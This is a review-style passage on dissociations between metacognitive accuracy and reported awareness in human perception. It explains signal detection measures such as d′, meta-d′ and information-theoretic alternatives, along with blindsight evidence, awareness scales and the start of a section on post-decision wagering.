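# Dissociations between metacognitive accuracy and reported awareness

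## Accuracy, confidence and reported awareness

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A witness relies on it when she tells a court how sure she is that she recognizes a face. Conscious perception is the experience of seeing the face. The two usually go together, and psychologists have long used confidence as a measure of awareness. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century experimenters Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow. The reasoning is that a person who feels she purely guessed was presumably unaware of any sensory information that guided her answer.

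That reasoning is doubtful if metacognitive accuracy and reported awareness can separate. Some patients with brain damage, and some healthy volunteers, seem to know when they are right about things they say they never saw. Other people report clear experiences but have little idea which of their answers are right. Psychologists call such a separation a dissociation, and most of the argument over the reported cases is about what the experimenters measured.

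### One faint pattern, four measurements

Suppose a screen shows a faint pattern of stripes, tilted left or right, for a few hundredths of a second. The observer presses a key to report the tilt, rates how sure she is of that answer, and then says how clearly she saw the pattern. After a few hundred flashes, the experimenter can work out four different things about her.

One is whether she is right. Her answer "left" is a first-order judgment, a judgment about the world. In signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from noisy evidence, this is a type-1 judgment. The measure d′ (read "d-prime") describes how well she tells the two tilts apart, independent of any preference for one key. An observer with no information about the tilt has a d′ of zero but will still be right about half the time, so a correct answer on a single flash is weak evidence that she can tell the tilts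 apart.

A person's confidence in an answer is a type-2 judgment. Their average confidence may depend more on temperament than on perception. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who performs reasonably well and is perfectly able to introspect, but is too shy or humble to rate their confidence in any answer above "low".

How well her confidence tracks her accuracy is a separate matter, called metacognitive sensitivity. Suppose she gets 140 of 200 flashes right and 60 wrong. If she was sure of 105 right answers and 15 wrong ones, her confidence distinguishes them well, because she was sure 75% of the time when right and 25% of the time when wrong. If she was sure of 105 right answers and 45 wrong ones, she was sure 75% of the time in both cases, so she is more confident overall but has no metacognitive sensitivity. Sensitivity is a property of a run of trials, so a single flash can't reveal it.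 It also has an upper limit. On the standard model, as Fleming and Lau explain, an observer who is purely guessing can't have any, because she is right only by chance and has no internal signal that distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones.

Metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors, is easy to confuse with calibration, the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who rates each of her correct answers 90% likely to be right and each of her errors 80% likely, but gets only 60% right overall. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, yet her ratings perfectly separate her correct answers from her errors. Someone who reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings are useless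 for identifying errors.

The last measurement is whether she reports having seen the pattern. Researchers often collect this as a visibility rating, which concerns how clear the stimulus was, not whether the answer was correct. Miyoshi, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence and metacognition*, note that visibility and confidence correspond closely when the task is to detect something, but can diverge when the task is to distinguish two clearly visible things. If the stripes were bold and black but tilted by a quarter of a degree, the observer could see them clearly and have no idea which way they leaned. This isn't a puzzle about consciousness, but it shows that "I saw it" and "I'm sure" are reports of different things.

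### Reports and experiences

A report of awareness is evidence of experience, but it can overstate or understate that experience. The observer has to decide how clear a glimpse must be before she calls it "seen". Signal detection theory calls the level of evidence she requires for an answer her criterion, and two people with identical glimpses may set it differently. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* (Samaha, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual worry that an observer who rates a stimulus "unseen" may have been partially aware of it.

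Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, take up the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, action and report. A key press directly shows only that information was available to guide the response. Researchers have to infer whether an experience accompanied the response, or whether the person had an experience that did not influence it.

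Metacognitive sensitivity cannot establish whether an observer had a conscious experience, because experimenters can score her confidence only against the stimulus on the screen, not against the experience itself. Suppose the stripes on the screen tilt left, but she vividly hallucinates stripes tilting right. She answers "right" with high confidence, and the experimenter records a confident error. If this happens often enough, her measured metacognitive sensitivity falls to zero, even though, as Fleming and Lau point out, she was having conscious experiences throughout.

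Some researchers avoid the problem through how they define awareness. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015), a study of briefly flashed patterns masked by a second image, counts an observer as aware of a target when her sense of being correct depends on whether a target was there. By this definition, even a non-visual hunch is conscious if it meaningfully tracks perception. The definition has a respectable history in psychophysics, but it leaves almost no room for accurate confidence without awareness, so adopting it settles much of the question before any data are collected.

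### The four combinations

Crossing good or poor metacognitive sensitivity with present or absent reports of awareness gives four cases.

| | Reports seeing the pattern | Reports not seeing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence tracks accuracy** | Ordinary seeing | Dissociation: the observer can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, but denies seeing what they were about |
| **Confidence does not track accuracy** | Dissociation: the observer reports a clear experience, but is as sure of her errors as of her correct answers | Ordinary guessing |

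In the bottom-left case, low metacognitive sensitivity is unremarkable if the task is very hard, because even an ideal judge of her own answers would have little. The case is interesting when the observer's answers show that she had good information about the tilt, but her confidence is a poor guide to whether they are correct.

The best-known evidence that vision can occur without awareness comes from damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain through which most visual signals pass. Damage on one side leaves a person blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported that such patients, who insisted they saw nothing in the blind area, could locate lights there when asked to guess. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported on a patient known as DB in 1974. According to *Visual perception from the perspective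 of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (2014), DB's eye movements matched the position of the light only weakly, but he could point to it accurately, and he could tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance. Weiskrantz had come to the question through work with monkeys. His student Nicholas Humphrey had spent years with one called Helen, who learned to run around obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor after losing her primary visual cortex. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), Humphrey recalls that DB was more surprised by his own success than anyone. Weiskrantz's group named the condition blindsight. In *Blindsight revisited* (1996), Weiskrantz reports that only a minority of patients with this damage show it, and that those who do tend to say they are "just guessing".

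Blindsight, on this description, is a dissociation between accuracy and awareness, which alone is neither of the dissociations in the table. A patient who answers correctly, denies seeing and cannot tell which of his answers are correct belongs with the guessers in the bottom-right cell, although his answers are more accurate than theirs. He belongs in the top-right cell only if his confidence rises and falls with his accuracy. Testing this requires a further measurement, which researchers have made mostly in a patient known as GY.

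### Two claims about monitoring and experience

These cases matter because an influential family of views ties consciousness to self-monitoring. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) divides consciousness into two kinds of computation. One makes selected information available throughout the brain, and the other monitors the brain's own computations and produces a subjective sense of certainty or error. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) restate this position, holding that a conscious machine would need both. Miyoshi and colleagues describe another version, in which monitoring is the source of perceptual experience. On this view, higher brain regions automatically assess whether activity in the sensory areas reflects something real outside, and a person sees consciously only when the assessment is positive.

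Discussions of such views conflate two claims. The first is that monitoring requires experience, so that nobody can track her own accuracy about a pattern without consciously perceiving it. The second is that experience requires monitoring, so that nobody can consciously perceive a pattern unless some process monitors the perceiving. Neither claim implies the other, and each dissociation tests only one of them. Accurate confidence about a pattern that truly produced no experience would refute the first claim but have no bearing on the second, since there would be no experience to examine. Vivid experience without monitoring would refute the second claim but leave open whether monitoring ever occurs without experience. Both dissociations would be a problem only for someone who holds that consciousness simply is self-monitoring.

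The milder view that monitoring is the function of consciousness is harder to refute. It is compatible with a few cases of unconscious monitoring, because an unconscious process might monitor more crudely or over a narrower range. The view would be much less plausible if unconscious monitoring turned out to be just as good, because conscious experience would then add nothing to monitoring.

Defenders of either claim can also dispute what counts as "monitoring". Fleming and colleagues describe a confidence rating as a behaviour about another behaviour, and it need not involve any representation of one's own mental state. An observer who rated herself "sure" whenever the stripes had high contrast would show good metacognitive sensitivity across a mix of strong and weak patterns, while attending only to the screen. Someone who believes that real self-monitoring requires experience can reply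 that this observer was not monitoring herself. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious because the person has a higher-order thought about it, yet he argues that metacognition and consciousness have little else in common. For example, a person with a name on the tip of her tongue knows that she knows it, but cannot bring the name itself to mind.

Similarly, experience with no monitoring would contradict the claim that experience requires monitoring, but experience with poor monitoring would not. An observer whose confidence is unrelated to her accuracy may be monitoring herself badly. The process that Miyoshi and colleagues describe checks whether a sensory signal is real, not whether "left" was the correct answer. *Organizational transitions in awareness* (2026) offers ordinary dreaming as a case of vivid experience with reduced reflective monitoring. Dreams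 are evidence against the idea that experience needs *reflective* self-evaluation, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it needs an automatic check, which might classify the dream as real.

*Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018) points out that if confidence and awareness do separate, researchers cannot use confidence judgments to find out what people consciously perceive, and that many experiments use them this way.

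### Questions to put to a claimed dissociation

Five questions cover most of the ways a claimed dissociation can turn out to be something else. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. *Which judgment is the confidence about?* An observer can be sure that something flashed and have no idea how it tilted. If her confidence concerns the flash, her accuracy score concerns the tilt and her awareness report concerns the stripes, then three measurements of three different things have come apart, and that is no surprise.

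2. *How did the researchers measure metacognitive sensitivity?* The obvious method is to correlate confidence with accuracy over trials. Fleming and Lau show that the usual correlations shift with a person's general willingness to say "sure", so a shy group and a bold group can differ on paper with the same underlying ability. A single overall self-rating ("how good is your eyesight, from 1 to 10?") is worse, because it cannot separate modesty from ignorance.

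3. *How did they measure awareness?* "Did you see it?" with only yes or no as answers forces every faint or odd impression into one of two boxes. Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), in *The nature of blindsight*, describe a five-step scale that includes "I felt something" below "I saw something", because patients with half-field blindness often talk that way about their blind side. The finer question can change the result. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the standard blindsight findings in a patient known as GR, then obtained results in a third experiment that pointed to severely degraded conscious vision.

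4. *Could one signal with two thresholds produce the result?* Imagine that each flash leaves an impression with a strength between 0 and 10, and that stronger impressions lead to more correct answers. The observer says "sure" from 4 upwards and "seen" from 7 upwards. Among the flashes she calls unseen, the ones between 4 and 7 will be confident and mostly right, and the ones below 4 will be unsure and closer to guesses. Her confidence tracks her accuracy for patterns she denies seeing, and nothing in her head has come apart except the standards for two words. A very lenient standard for "seen" gives the reverse pattern, with reports of awareness on flashes too weak to support useful confidence. Critics made an argument of this kind against blindsight in 1983, holding that the patients had poor vision and a strict criterion for calling it sight.

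5. *Was performance matched?* Easier tasks bring more correct answers, more confidence, clearer experiences and higher metacognitive sensitivity all at once. If the "seen" flashes were also the easy ones, a difference in sensitivity between seen and unseen may come from difficulty alone. The remedy is to compare two conditions with equal d′. It has to be two conditions, because d′ describes a set of trials and no single flash has one. Samaha and colleagues built their experiment this way, with visual stimuli that people discriminated equally well but rated with different confidence. Derrien and colleagues cite a clinical counterpart: even when experimenters equalise performance between the sighted and blind halves of the visual field, patients with blindsight report awareness only on the sighted side.

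## Measuring whether confidence tracks accuracy

### Internal evidence, the criterion and d′

Signal detection theory starts from the fact that the same stimulus affects an observer differently each time. Suppose an observer judges the tilt of faint stripes, which lean right on half of the flashes and left on the other half. The theory treats the internal evidence from each flash as a single number, positive if it favours "right" and negative if it favours "left". Because eyes and brains are noisy, a right-tilted pattern usually produces a positive number but sometimes a negative one. Over many flashes, the numbers from right-tilted patterns form a bell curve centred a little above zero, and those from left-tilted patterns form one centred the same distance below. The observer makes mistakes because the two curves overlap.

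In the theory, the observer answers "right" whenever the number exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. If she has no preference for either answer, she puts the criterion midway between the curves. If the experimenter pays her extra for correct "left" answers, she may raise the criterion, and she will then say "right" less often whichever way the stripes tilt. The curves don't move, because the payment doesn't change what she can see.

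The measure d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation (their spread). Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two rates are enough to work out the distance. The hit rate is the share of right-tilted patterns that she calls "right", and the false alarm rate is the share of left-tilted patterns that she calls "right". Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formula:

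d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is 0.5 and z(31%) is −0.5. An observer who calls 69% of the right-tilted patterns and 31% of the left-tilted ones "right" therefore has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and 69% of her answers are correct. If she moves her criterion up by half a unit, her hit rate falls to 50% and her false alarm rate to 16%. Her accuracy drops to 67%, but her d′ is 0 − (−1), which is still 1.

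The formula depends on the curves being bell-shaped and equally wide. According to Maniscalco and Lau, the model closely fits data from many kinds of experiment. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) add in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* that equal width may be a safer assumption when people tell two stimuli apart than when they report whether a stimulus was present.

### Confidence as a second task

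After each answer, the observer says whether she is sure of it. Researchers treat this as a second task, in which she sorts her own answers into right and wrong. A type-2 hit is a correct answer she was sure of, and a type-2 false alarm is a wrong answer she was sure of.

In the simplest model, her confidence comes from the same number as her answer. The farther that number is from the midpoint, the stronger the evidence for one tilt over the other. She adds two more thresholds, one on each side of the midpoint, and says "sure" when the number falls outside the range between them.

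If an observer has a d′ of 1, a criterion at the midpoint (0) and confidence thresholds 1 unit either side of it, the signal detection model determines how often she will be sure of her answers. When a right-tilted pattern is flashed, her internal evidence follows a normal curve centred at 0.5. She correctly answers "right" when the evidence is above 0, which happens on 69% of these flashes, and she is also sure when it is above 1, which happens on 31%. She is therefore sure of 31/69, or about 45%, of her correct answers.

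The curve for left-tilted patterns is centred at −0.5, and she wrongly answers "right" on 31% of these flashes. She is sure of that answer only when the number is above 1, which is 1.5 units from the centre. This happens on 6.7% of the flashes, so she is sure of 6.7/31, or about 22%, of these wrong answers. The same percentages apply to her "left" answers, by symmetry. Over the whole run, she is sure of 309 of her 691 correct answers and 67 of her 309 wrong ones.

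Researchers often summarise these counts with a correlation between confidence and accuracy, either phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient, or gamma, a rank correlation that memory researchers have favoured. Another summary, "type-2 d′", comes from putting the two type-2 rates into the formula for d′. The table shows all three measures for this observer as she becomes less willing to say "sure", with the case just described in the middle row. Her d′ is 1 throughout and her confidence always uses all of her evidence, so any differences between rows come only from her willingness to say "sure".

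| Says "sure" when the evidence is beyond | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | Phi | Gamma | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units | 87% | 73% | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 unit | 45% | 22% | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 2 units | 10% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The participant knows exactly as much about her own accuracy in the bottom row as in the top row, but gamma and type-2 d′ are both more than 50% higher in the bottom row. Phi rises and then falls down the table. Fleming and Lau cite a large simulation study by Masson and Rotello, which also found that gamma depends on how readily people say they are sure.

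Type-2 d′ uses the d′ formula where it does not apply, although it looks more principled than a correlation. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. But when an observer answers "right", the evidence behind her correct answers is the part of one bell curve that lies above the criterion, and the evidence behind her wrong answers is the tail of another. Barrett and colleagues calculated that with d′ fixed at 1 and thresholds in a range that real observers might use, type-2 d′ could be as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.95. With extreme thresholds, it could be negative or larger than d′ itself.

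Another approach makes no assumption about the shape of the curves. If people rate confidence from 1 to 4, a researcher can count only 4s as "sure", then 3s and 4s, then everything above 1, and plot the type-2 hit rate against the type-2 false alarm rate each time. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 for someone with no metacognitive sensitivity and larger for someone with more. Fleming and Lau recommend this over the correlations because it does not depend on how readily a person generally reports being sure. But the area also grows when the task gets easier, and it shifts with the criterion for the first answer, so it is safest to use when performance is matched.

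### a′ and the blindsight patient

In 2001 Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler proposed type-2 d′, which they called a′, as a measure of awareness. They reasoned that confidence should reflect awareness, so people who are aware of the information behind their answers should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If a′ were also free of response bias, a d′ above zero with an a′ of zero would show perception without awareness. It would also rule out the old objection that the person was merely reluctant to report being sure.

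Evans and Azzopardi tested this claim in 2007. Their calculations showed that a′ could be negative, zero or positive at the same d′, depending only on how often people said "sure". They suggested that Kunimoto and colleagues had missed this because their method may have kept people's bias artificially close to zero. When Evans and Azzopardi repeated the procedure without limiting how many answers people could rate as high or low in confidence, a′ varied with bias in every participant. In a second experiment, they raised a′ by manipulating bias.

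They also calculated a′ from existing data on a patient with blindsight. It varied but was always well above zero.

Evans and Azzopardi took the patient's positive a′ as further evidence against the measure. His lack of awareness was well documented, so a valid measure of awareness should have been near zero. But this argument assumes that a′ measures awareness. Someone who regards a′ as a rough measure of metacognitive sensitivity can conclude instead that the patient's confidence partly tracked his accuracy about things he said he did not see. Whether a reader sees a faulty measure or a dissociation therefore depends on whether they already believe that accurate confidence requires awareness.

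The second reading has some merit. Bias distorts the size of a′, but if a person's confidence is unrelated to his answers or the evidence behind them, his two type-2 rates will be equal and a′ will be zero, however often he reports high confidence. However, a′ can be above zero when his confidence depends only on which answer he gives. Suppose a patient has to say whether a light appeared, has a d′ of 1, and says "yes" only when the evidence is at least 1 unit above the midpoint. His "yes" answers will be right 82% of the time and his "no" answers only 57% of the time. If he is sure of every "yes" and unsure of every "no", his a′ is about 0.67, even though he cannot tell which of his "yes" answers are correct, or which of his "no" answers are. To rule this out, a researcher has to score confidence separately for each kind of answer.

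### meta-d′

Maniscalco and Lau developed a measure, meta-d′, that deals with both problems. The model above predicts how often an ideal observer with a given d′ and thresholds will be sure when right and when wrong. Their method uses the model in reverse to find meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings a person actually gave.

Suppose a second observer sees the same 1,000 flashes and also gets 691 right, so her d′ is 1. But she is sure of 356 of her correct answers (52%) and 122 of her wrong ones (40%). To find her meta-d′, we take ideal observers with different values of d′ and set each one's confidence threshold so that it is sure of 52% of its correct answers. We can then predict how often each will be sure when wrong.

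| d′ of the ideal observer | Sure when right | Sure when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 40% |
| 0 | 52% | 52% |

The third row matches, so the real observer's meta-d′ is 0.5. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.5, the curves are centred at 0.25 and −0.25, and the threshold that fits is 0.75. This ideal observer would be right on 60% of the flashes and both right and sure on 31%, so she would be sure of about 52% of her correct answers (31/60). She would be wrong on 40% and both wrong and sure on 16%, so she would be sure of 40% of her wrong answers (16/40). The real observer's answers reflect a d′ of 1, but her confidence reflects only 0.5, so her metacognitive efficiency, meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.5.

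A third observer also gets 691 right but is sure of half of her correct answers and half of her wrong ones. An ideal observer would be sure equally often when right and when wrong only if her two curves coincided, so the third observer's meta-d′ and efficiency are both 0. The first observer's meta-d′ is 1, as expected, in every row of the earlier table, whether she says "sure" almost always or almost never.

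In real data, people usually rate confidence on several levels, and their ratings after "left" and "right" answers rarely fit one ideal observer exactly. The software therefore estimates the meta-d′ and thresholds that make the observed counts most probable, keeping the criterion for the first answer in the same relative position as the person's own. Because it scores the two kinds of answer separately, the estimate isn't distorted when a patient is simply surer of every "yes".

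Maniscalco and Lau describe meta-d′ as "descriptive but not explanatory". They simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise that affected her confidence but not her answers. The added noise was as large as the noise in the original evidence, and her meta-d′ was 1.07. Fleming and Lau point out that confidence thresholds that vary from trial to trial also lower metacognitive efficiency, and that researchers cannot tell from meta-d′ which of the two is responsible. A low score shows that information was lost somewhere between the evidence and the rating, but it takes another experiment to find out where.

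The right measure depends on the claim being tested. Maniscalco and Lau compare two people who both have a meta-d′ of 1, one with a d′ of 1 and the other with a d′ of 2. Their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the first person uses all of her evidence and the second uses only half. A meta-d′ reliably above zero is enough to show that people know something about their accuracy without awareness. To show that they monitor themselves as well without awareness as with it, researchers have to compare efficiencies (meta-d′/d′).

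In detection tasks, confidence may track accuracy better after "yes" than after "no". One explanation is that people have less insight into their reports of absence. Another is that the evidence varies more when a stimulus is present than when it is absent, which Maniscalco and Lau show can produce almost the same data. It may not be possible to tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

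### When meta-d′ exceeds d′

In the simple model, meta-d′ can't exceed d′, except through sampling error, because the answer and the confidence rating both come from the same number. If the observer uses all the information in that number for her rating, meta-d′ equals d′. If noise or carelessness affects the rating, meta-d′ is lower.

Dayan (2023) notes in *Metacognitive Information Theory* that an observer who bases her answer and her confidence on the same evidence could never rate that answer as less than 50% likely to be right, because if the evidence favoured the other answer, she would have given that one. But people often know that they have just pressed the wrong key.

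Meta-d′ can exceed d′ only if confidence draws on something that the answer did not. This can happen when an observer rushes her answer. She presses a key at once, her visual system goes on processing the flash, and by the time she rates her confidence she knows more than she did when she answered. Barrett and colleagues modelled a signal that strengthens between the answer and the rating, and meta-d′ almost always exceeded d′ in the cases they examined. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, adds that confidence can also draw on hunches and on knowledge of other influences on one's performance. For example, an observer who realizes that she blinked has a good reason to doubt her answer, even though the blink is not evidence about the tilt. Dayan discusses "second-order" models, in which the process that rates an answer uses evidence partly separate from the evidence behind the answer.

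Some experiments with barely visible stimuli have produced values of meta-d′ above d′. This doesn't necessarily mean that the observers had a second source of knowledge, as Rahnev (2025) warns in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. Mixing easy and hard trials can also produce this result. Suppose half of the flashes are so faint that d′ is 0 and the other half are so clear that d′ is 3, and an observer with only one signal says "sure" whenever it is more than 1.5 units from the midpoint. If a researcher pools all the trials, the observer's d′ is 1.15. She is sure of 40% of her correct answers and 12% of her wrong ones, which corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 1.34. Her efficiency (meta-d′/d′) appears to be 1.17, even though she has no extra information, because the pooled evidence doesn't follow the pair of bell curves in the model.

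The shape of the noise can do the same thing at a single level of difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) compares three ideal observers who are all right 70% of the time. The first has the usual bell-shaped noise. The second has evidence of uniform quality, so each of her answers is 70% likely to be right and she can't tell which are more reliable. The third knows the answer for certain on 40% of trials and guesses on the other 60%, which Meyen and colleagues consider a rough picture of what happens with general knowledge questions. She is never wrong when she is sure. On the bell-curve model, only an observer with an infinite d′ could achieve that, so her estimated meta-d′ would be enormous although her d′ is about 1. If faint flashes sometimes register fully and sometimes not at all, ordinary observers could appear to have more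 information when rating their confidence than when choosing their answers.

### Choosing a measure

No measure avoids all of these problems. Rahnev compared 17 measures on six large data sets from earlier experiments. To check whether each measure detected metacognitive sensitivity at all, Rahnev lowered a few confidence ratings on correct trials and raised a few on errors. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In one data set, changing only 2% of the trials reduced average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98.

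The measures differed much more in how strongly they depended on task difficulty. Rahnev expressed this as an effect size, the gap between easy and hard conditions in standard deviations. For meta-d′ the gap was 2.47, so large that a raw difference in meta-d′ between two conditions is almost uninterpretable if one was easier. Dividing by d′ reduced the gap to −0.18. Subtracting d′ instead, as some researchers do, over-corrected, giving a gap of −0.58. The ratio meta-d′/d′ was also affected by confidence bias, and was somewhat higher when ratings were higher overall. Rahnev still recommends it as the default, because none of the alternatives was clearly better, and suggests checking important results with a measure that errs in the opposite direction, such as "meta-noise", which comes from an explicit model of how noise corrupts confidence.

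Rahnev found that the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ becomes unstable when d′ is small, and advises a d′ above 1, which means an accuracy of about 69% or more. This is awkward for research on dissociations, because studies of unseen stimuli often need faint ones. If a participant's true d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.2, but sampling error produces estimates of 0.1 and 0.3, the estimated efficiency is 3 instead of 1. When d′ is this low, it is safer to examine meta-d′ and d′ separately than to use their ratio.

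Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person, because with 50 the two halves of a person's data agreed poorly. Even with 400 trials, efficiency scores from different days agreed only weakly, with a reliability of 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure comes from a single data set, but it suggests that one session is a poor guide to whether a particular person has unusually good or bad insight. Comparisons between conditions within the same people are less affected.

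Fleming's HMeta-d is a hierarchical Bayesian method for fitting the same model when each person contributes few trials. It estimates everyone's efficiency together with the group average, and people with noisy data have less influence on that average. Researchers usually calculate one number per person and compare the averages, which ignores how uncertain each number is. Fleming's simulations show that the hierarchical method does better when data are scarce, as they often are with patients. The method is now a common choice, and *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025) used it to estimate efficiency. But it relies on combining data from a group, so it is less useful in blindsight research, where the most important evidence often comes from one patient. It also keeps the model's assumption of bell-shaped distributions.

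Information-theoretic measures don't need them. Dayan's version, meta-𝓘, is the average amount by which learning the confidence rating reduces a researcher's uncertainty about whether an answer was right. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In Dayan's example, a participant got 855 of 998 trials right, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether any one answer was right. The participant was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence trials. Knowing the rating reduces the average uncertainty to 0.499 bits, so meta-𝓘 is 0.094 bits. For the three observers with 691 correct answers, the same calculation gives about 0.036, 0.009 and 0 bits.

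Meta-𝓘 also reflects finer distinctions in confidence, such as reliably telling an 80% chance of being right from an 85% chance, which meta-d′ normally doesn't capture. But raw meta-𝓘 depends on how hard the task is, just as meta-d′ does, so Meyen and colleagues propose a correction. They calculate the least and the most information that an observer with a given accuracy could provide, and place her on a scale from 0 to 1 between those limits. With 70% accuracy and two equally likely answers, the limits are 0.12 and 0.40 bits about the correct answer. An observer with bell-shaped noise, who is ideal under the standard model, provides 0.18 bits, which puts her much closer to the bottom of the scale than to the top.

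These measures capture how much a person's confidence ratings reveal about their accuracy, but not whether the person uses the ratings correctly. Fitousi (2025) notes in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* that a rater who swapped the labels "correct" and "incorrect" could still count as efficient. Someone who was sure of all her errors and unsure of all her correct answers would get a perfect score. Fitousi tried Dayan's measure and several related ones on data from a face-matching task and found that they broadly agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but researchers have much less experience with these measures than with meta-d′.

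Most researchers have not switched. *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* (2026) still reports d′, meta-d′ and their ratio, and its results show why all three are useful. Distracting information clearly lowered d′ but had no significant overall effect on meta-d′, so reporting meta-d′ alone would have missed most of the effect of distraction. The available measures are less adequate outside simple two-choice tasks. *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (2026) notes that tasks in which people learn from rewards have lacked a suitable framework for estimating metacognitive ability.

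The other half of the problem is measuring a person's overall tendency to be confident. Romanazzi, Pasini and colleagues (2026), in *Building worlds of your own*, argue that researchers should measure this with the thresholds from the meta-d′ model instead of average confidence. They favour an index that divides the distance between the criterion and the confidence thresholds by meta-d′, so larger values mean more caution. But on this index, a person can score as more cautious than someone who says "sure" less often. The first observer's threshold was 1 unit from the midpoint and her meta-d′ was 1, so she scores 1. The second observer's fitted threshold was 0.75 and her meta-d′ was 0.5, so she scores 1.5, even though she said "sure" on 48% of the flashes and the first observer on only 38%. The third observer has no score, because the index is undefined when meta-d′ is zero.

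## Measuring reported awareness and allowing for response bias

An experimenter can check a confidence rating against the correct answer, but has nothing to check a report of awareness against. The available methods deal with this problem differently, and none removes it.

### Reports, scales and ratings

The simplest method is to ask the observer whether she saw the stimulus, a question that is easy to understand and is about the experience itself. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a nineteenth-century experiment in which people who reported only a faint blur could still identify letters and digits better than chance. In 1960 Charles Eriksen objected that such reports may show only how much a person needs to see before she says she saw something. Many researchers then switched to an objective test, which counts an observer as unaware only if she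 can't tell the stimuli apart at all. This test doesn't depend on what she is willing to call "seen", but it would count a blindsight patient who locates lights correctly as aware of them, even if he denies seeing them.

With a graded scale, people still report their experience, but they can also report faint impressions. The best known is the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Its inventors, Ramsøy and Overgaard, asked five people to create their own scales for describing briefly flashed stimuli. All five settled on four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image. Confidence ratings may suit people who find it hard to describe what they experienced, since they only have to say how sure they are of an answer. Researchers can also have them bet on the answer.

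*Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) compared these three methods. Volunteers saw a circle, square, diamond or triangle for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, followed by a masking image that combined all four shapes. After naming the shape, 12 volunteers rated how clearly they had seen it, 12 rated their confidence, and 12 placed an imaginary bet of €5 to €20. If people are right more often than the 25% expected by chance when they give the lowest rating, either they have unconscious knowledge or the scale has missed some of their experience.

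| Method | Correct at the lowest rating (chance is 25%) | Odds of a correct answer, per extra scale point |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility scale | 28% | multiplied by 6.3 |
| Confidence | 37% | multiplied by 3.8 |
| Bets | 42% | multiplied by 3.9 |

Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the visibility scale misses the least awareness. Participants who rated visibility used the scale's middle steps for intermediate exposure times, whereas those who placed bets mostly bet the minimum or the maximum.

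Dienes and Seth (2010), in *Measuring any conscious content versus measuring the relevant conscious content*, accept the data but not the conclusion. They describe an experiment by Perrig and Eckstein, who joined words to their own reflections so that each looked like a row of odd shapes. People saw these for three quarters of a second, and even those who noticed only odd shapes were more likely to use the hidden word when they later completed a word from its first letters. Such a person could truthfully report an absolutely clear image without having consciously seen a word. Similarly, a volunteer who reports a brief glimpse may have been aware of a flash but had no idea it was a square. Dienes and Seth therefore think confidence is usually the better guide to whether the information behind an answer was conscious. The exception they allow is someone who relies on a detail she saw but believes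 it to be useless, and so says she is guessing even though all of her perception was conscious.

Their advice doesn't help researchers looking for confidence without awareness, because they need a measure of awareness that isn't itself a confidence rating.

### Betting

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed using bets to measure awareness directly. The observer answers, then bets a small or large sum at even odds that the answer is right. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring bets to questions. People may be too unsure or embarrassed to report a hunch, but money gives them a motive to reveal it. They may also understand words like "aware" differently, and what they report can depend on how someone asks. In 1911 Édouard Claparède described pricking an amnesic patient with a pin hidden in his hand. She later withdrew her hand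 whenever she saw him, but denied any memory of the pin. When he kept asking why, she said that someone might have a pin in his hand.

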